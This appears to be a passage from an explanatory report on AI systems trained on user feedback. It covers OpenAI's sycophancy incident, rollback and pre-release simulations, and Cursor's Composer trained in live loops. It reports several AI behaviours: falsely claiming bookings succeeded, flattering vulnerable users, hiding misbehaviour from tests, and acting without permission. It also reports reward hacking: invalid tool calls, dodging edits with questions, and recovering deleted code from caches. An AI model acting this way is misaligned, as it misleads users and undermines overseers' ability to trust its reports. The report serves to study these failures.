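Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding general safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on the public tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to nudge users away from booking.

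The users and their ratings were artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a few real users reward harmful replies. They also found harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Sharma and colleagues later found that Claude users gave more thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their beliefs, which makes it more plausible that some real users reward harmful replies. But neither study tested whether a model learns to single out vulnerable users.

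OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour and did not report whether some kinds of users were affected more than others, so the ChatGPT incident does not confirm this part of the simulation.

### What a rollback repairs

Restoring an earlier version undoes everything an update changed, even if engineers do not yet know which change caused the fault. OpenAI could therefore withdraw the April update before it finished investigating. A rollback also removes any improvements the update made and requires the operator to keep the old version ready to run.

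The change to the system prompt was a hot-fix that left the model's learned tendency to flatter in place. OpenAI noted in its *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published in August 2025, that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than further training does. Besides rolling back the update, OpenAI had adjusted the system prompt for the version it restored.

A rollback does not undo advice that users have already followed. It also leaves the update's conversations and ratings in the logs. If the operator trains the next version on the thumbs-up ratings users gave flattering replies, the same fault could return. The safest course would be to exclude those ratings or have someone check them before training. OpenAI did not say what it did with the ratings from those days.

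A rollback also does not fix faults that the old version already had. OpenAI's measurements after it withdrew the update showed that GPT-4o still had room for improvement.

### New rewards and new measurements

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account of the incident, it had already promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

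By August 2025, OpenAI had made sycophancy part of both training and testing. For GPT-5, it scored replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The results were better than GPT-4o's:

| Model | Sycophancy score offline (lower is better) | Change in live prevalence from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
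| GPT-5, thinking model | 0.040 | – |

The live figures came from early A/B tests. OpenAI called them preliminary and gave only relative changes, not the underlying rates. The measured improvement also depends on whether the scoring method recognises subtle flattery, and the figures may overstate the improvement if the same method supplied both the training reward and the test score.

GPT-5 still learned from user behaviour in another way, through a new router in ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and measured correctness. Including correctness gives some protection against the router choosing a model merely because its answers please users.

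Flattery remains a problem across the industry. Stanford researchers found that nearly half of the known language model weaknesses they studied had disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them. Agreeing too readily with users was one of three that grew, according to Губайловский's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on the Russian site TechInsider.

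On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. With this update, OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which its release process in April had not included.

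### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a real ChatGPT conversation up to one of the user's messages and replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. Another model then checks the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 simulation, also worked on this method.

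Simulating deployment addresses a weakness that earlier research had exposed. A model that has learned to target vulnerable users may behave well on a public test because the prompts lack the cues it responds to. Real conversations are more likely to contain those cues, and they look less like tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

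The researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had previously caused trouble, were right in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts of actual rates were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

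Sycophancy was not one of the 20 categories. The two closest to the harms of April 2025 show how far off the forecasts could be. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Both forecasts were below the old model's rates, but the actual rates rose. Anyone who based a release decision on these forecasts would have missed a 2.5-fold increase in replies that encouraged emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors across all categories to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to reduce.

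Rare behaviour is a harder problem. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If vulnerable users sent 2% of all messages and received a harmful reply to 1 in 10,000 of theirs, the overall rate would be 1 in 500,000. Testing more conversations from that group would help only if the operator could identify those users.

OpenAI piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 and used similar estimates for GPT-5.5. The company says the simulations have already influenced deployment decisions.

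*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank also simulates conversations before release, running 100 in under ten minutes to test its customer-service agents. It reports that the tests caught changes for the worse in behaviour and failed calls to other software. But Nubank uses imitations of any tools that could change an account, so the tests do not cover what happens in the real systems behind them. The tests would catch an agent that lies about a failed transaction, like the booking assistant in the 2024 simulation, only if the imitations sometimes failed too.

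### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The model had, however, become less prone to laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it became difficult.

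*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI now lets behavioural tests block a launch, since in April 2025 it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. But the company had measured these two faults, whereas in 2025 it had only testers' impressions to weigh against good results. The cancellation did not test OpenAI's harder promise, which was to stop a release on such impressions even when users like the new model.

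## Cursor's Composer: retraining every few hours on user responses

Cursor has changed its coding agent in many small steps, releasing a new version as often as every five hours, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 update changed ChatGPT in one large step. Cursor's agent runs on a model called Composer, which answers a request such as "fix this bug" by reading files, running commands and editing code. Composer does each of these things by making a tool call, a structured instruction that the editor's software carries out.

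### The five-hour loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. The current version works for users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of fixed tests. One of them is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
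5. If the tests show no significant regression, the new version replaces the old one and starts to produce the next batch of data.

The engineers had first used this approach on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of Tab's reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability *p* of being accepted earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 25%, so the model should show nothing when *p* is lower.

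The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer bad ones. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of 0 for doing nothing. Similar zeros appeared by accident in Composer and caused both defects described below.

### Why Cursor keeps the data fresh

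Training on a model's own current behaviour is called on-policy learning. Cursor uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\right]$$

Here *J* is the average reward, and the actions *a* must come from the policy being trained. Data from the current model meets this requirement, so every weight is 1. After an update, the old records come from a different policy, and off-policy learning would have to reweight them. Such weights already become unmanageable for chat replies, and a coding session is far longer.

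Jackson and colleagues say that the short cycle keeps Composer's data "fully or almost-fully on-policy". They add that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Fresh data does not correct a wrong reward, however, and it provides little evidence about actions the current model rarely takes. The signal is still so noisy that each update needs a large batch. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, called the live loop "pretty inefficient", partly because processors sit idle while waiting for new data. The model also has to be good before the loop starts, or people won't use it. Most of Composer's training therefore takes place on simulated tasks.

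Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explained another advantage of simulation in the same interview. The model can attempt a simulated task 16 or 128 times, so the training program can compare the attempts. A live request gives only one attempt, and if it goes wrong, a user gets the bad result.

Frequent releases also leave little time for checks. The published sequence has no A/B test before each release, and a five-hour cycle allows up to 33 releases a week. Declines too small for the tests to detect could therefore add up within days, as could the declines that Alexa's guard-rails allowed.

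### The A/B results

Cursor did run an A/B test on Composer 1.5, among users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not report sample sizes, confidence intervals, starting rates, how long the test ran, or how long an edit had to survive to count as persistent. Cursor has enough traffic to measure changes of this size, but readers cannot check whether the test was large enough to do so. If 10% of conversations originally contained a dissatisfied follow-up and the changes are relative, a test would need about 140,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

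The results also don't show how much of the gain came from retraining every few hours, since a single update on the same data might have done as well. The first two measures may also overlap with the reward, which Cassano declined to describe when the interviewer asked about it. If Composer trained on those measures, they are weak evidence that users got better code, like the thumbs ratings in OpenAI's A/B test.

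### Broken tool calls that escaped the penalty

Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls, such as calls to a tool that does not exist. An invalid call therefore never received a negative reward, so Composer began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but training with these rewards is enough to produce the behavior without any intention.

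Take a hard task with two possible actions. Composer makes a valid attempt with probability 0.9 and a broken call with probability 0.1. Valid attempts succeed 20% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise earn −1, so their average reward is −0.6. On average, training changes the network's score for action *a* in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\left(r(a) - \bar{r}\right)$$

where *r̄* is the average reward over both actions. Dropping an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.

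| Treatment of broken calls | Average reward, both actions | Push on valid attempts | Push on broken calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (in effect, 0) | −0.54 | −0.054 | +0.054 |
| Reward of −0.3 | −0.57 | −0.027 | +0.027 |
| Reward of −1 | −0.64 | +0.036 | −0.036 |

In the top row, the broken call always receives zero reward, but it becomes more likely because training lowers the probability of the alternative. If each update changes the scores by exactly these amounts, recalculated each time, the broken call's probability rises from 10% to about 39% after ten updates. On an easy task, where valid attempts receive a positive average reward, the same rule makes broken calls rarer. This matches the pattern Cursor found.

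Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. The middle row shows that the penalty has to be large enough. A broken call at −0.3 still scores higher than a valid attempt at −0.6, so broken calls keep becoming more common on the hardest tasks.

Comparing several attempts at the same task would remove this pressure. If the training program subtracts the average reward of the valid attempts from each one's reward, the pushes cancel out and the dropped calls gain nothing. A live request has no second attempt to compare with, so this loophole is probably more dangerous in live training than in simulation.

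Discarding data can be safe if the model has no way to choose the discarded action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) shows that training penalises bad valid actions but not invalid ones. The missing penalty does no harm in that system because software removes invalid actions before the model chooses, as Microsoft's business rules did. Cursor, however, removed invalid actions only after Composer had made them.

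Researchers have had similar trouble with attempts that reach the length limit before finishing. Many training programs exclude these because an unfinished answer is hard to judge. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that one earlier team found this made outputs grow too quickly, and that Cursor kept such attempts in its simulated training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case in which many good attempts were long, so excluding the unfinished ones discarded most of the batch. The reward stopped improving, and the training loss didn't show why. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), an unfinished attempt doesn't train the model directly, but its reward still counts towards its group's average.

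The same paper reports an independent example of malformed calls spreading. At first, the researchers returned an error message after a malformed call and let the model continue. After about 40 training steps, small models often produced so many malformed calls that training crashed.

Even a penalty may be too weak in a long session. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, explains that one error among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. The engineers therefore added feedback at the point of the mistake. They insert a hint, such as a list of the available tools, and record how it changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model, on that turn only, to give similar probabilities without the hint.

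### Questions in place of edits

The second defect was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a lower reward for a bad edit by not writing the code. The share of responses with edits fell. This defect was harder to see than the first because asking a question is often the right thing to do.

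With a reward of 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question, editing has a higher expected reward than asking only if the chance of a good edit is above 50%. If a bug is so difficult that the chance is lower, the user would get a question even when the request is perfectly clear. A reward of −0.2 for each question would lower the threshold to 40%.

A fixed threshold would make the editing rate fall and then settle. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive "never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward function, and that editing rates would otherwise have fallen "precipitously". They do not explain the quirk, but comparing edits with a changing average could keep the incentive from reversing. Suppose training compares each edit with the average edit and treats a question as neutral. Five equally common kinds of edit succeed 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, so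 the average is 70%. Training replaces the two below-average kinds with questions, which raises the average to 80%. The 70% edits are now below average, and once they are replaced, the 80% edits are too, so eventually only the 90% edits remain.

Cursor noticed the fall in Composer's editing rate through monitoring, and then changed the reward function to stabilise it. It did not publish the new formula. A simple target for the editing rate would be risky, since Composer could meet it by making unnecessary edits. The tests for Composer 2 cover both kinds of mistake. One checks how the model handles ambiguous requests, and another checks that it doesn't edit code when the user only asked a question.

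This defect could also have improved the figures in the A/B test. Suppose 90% of edits persist on 70 easy requests and 50% persist on 30 hard ones. If Composer edits every time, 78 of 100 edits persist. If it asks a question on every hard request, 63 of 70 persist, which raises the rate to 90% but leaves users with 15 fewer lasting edits. Asking a question is probably also faster than writing code, which would reduce latency. Cursor did not say whether the test came before or after the repair, so the editing rate should be reported alongside the other three measures.

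### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking but makes the hacking harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want working software and object when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Cassano also values real use because models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and then behave differently.

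This is persuasive for failures that users notice quickly, but neither of Cursor's two examples shows a user's complaint leading to the repair. In the first, the training loop discarded the examples that contained broken calls, so a complaint about a broken call could not have affected the reward through that example. Counting discarded examples by type would have been a better way to detect the defect. In the second, engineers found the defect by tracking a behaviour that the reward did not score properly.

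Cheating in simulated tasks is sometimes caught too. While training Composer 2.5 on tasks that required rebuilding deleted features, Cursor found that the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another case, the model decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface. Automated monitoring helped the engineers find both cases.

Users also miss damage that builds up slowly. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Both increases lasted and slowed later work.

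Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent could run on models from several companies, so the results do not measure Composer's live training. They do show a problem that a fast loop can miss. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and an edit that persists counts as a success even if it makes the code harder to maintain. Jackson and colleagues point out that directly rewarding low complexity would not fully solve this, because a model can game the measure by splitting code into artificially small functions.

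### Later production loops

Longer tasks will make the five-hour cycle harder to keep. An agent that works alone for hours gets fewer reactions, although each one is to a finished result. If a reaction arrives after several updates, the data is no longer on-policy. Cassano expected that Cursor would eventually have to lengthen the cycle.

It is unclear whether Cursor still uses the loop. Its announcement of Composer 2.5 describes training on simulated tasks and does not mention live updates. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, does not mention them either, although Grok 4.5, built with SpaceXAI, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with agents. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Cursor (2026). In *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November that the editor is now called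 Grok Build but keeps the software that runs its agent.

Better evidence for frequent updating comes from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where a language model recommends search queries. In a ten-day A/B test reported in *AIGQ* (2026), daily reinforcement learning updates with a reward based on clicks consistently raised the click rate. Unlike Cursor's test, this one isolated the effect of updating, but clicks are a narrow measure of whether a recommendation helped.

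Other developers have published tools for similar loops. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents while they are in use, based on users' replies and corrections and on tool output. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* imitates Cursor's method for code completion, but adds an A/B test that a new model must win before it goes into production.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) addresses the problem of having only one attempt per request. The system saves a copy of the user's workspace before the agent starts. After the user reacts, the agent repeats the task several times in separate copies, leaving the original untouched. The system scores these attempts against a checklist derived from the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback. This lets it compare several attempts at the same request without exposing users to the extra failures,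 but it again doesn't score anything missing from the checklist.

Some companies have kept people in the process and released models more slowly. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, previewed its SWE-1.6 model with a small group of users in March 2026. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* acknowledges that the model overthought problems and checked its own work too much. Cognition then repeated the later stage of training from scratch, with user experience as an explicit goal, and reported a dramatic improvement the following month.

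Microsoft's current tools for business agents can change an agent without retraining its model. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes an optimizer that uses records of live use, expert annotations and test results to propose and rank changes to an agent's instructions, skills or choice of model. The optimizer was still in preview in November 2026. Microsoft (2026) combines it with regression tests and a controlled release process. An engineer can read a changed instruction and remove it if it causes trouble, which is much harder to do with a change spread across all of a model's weights.
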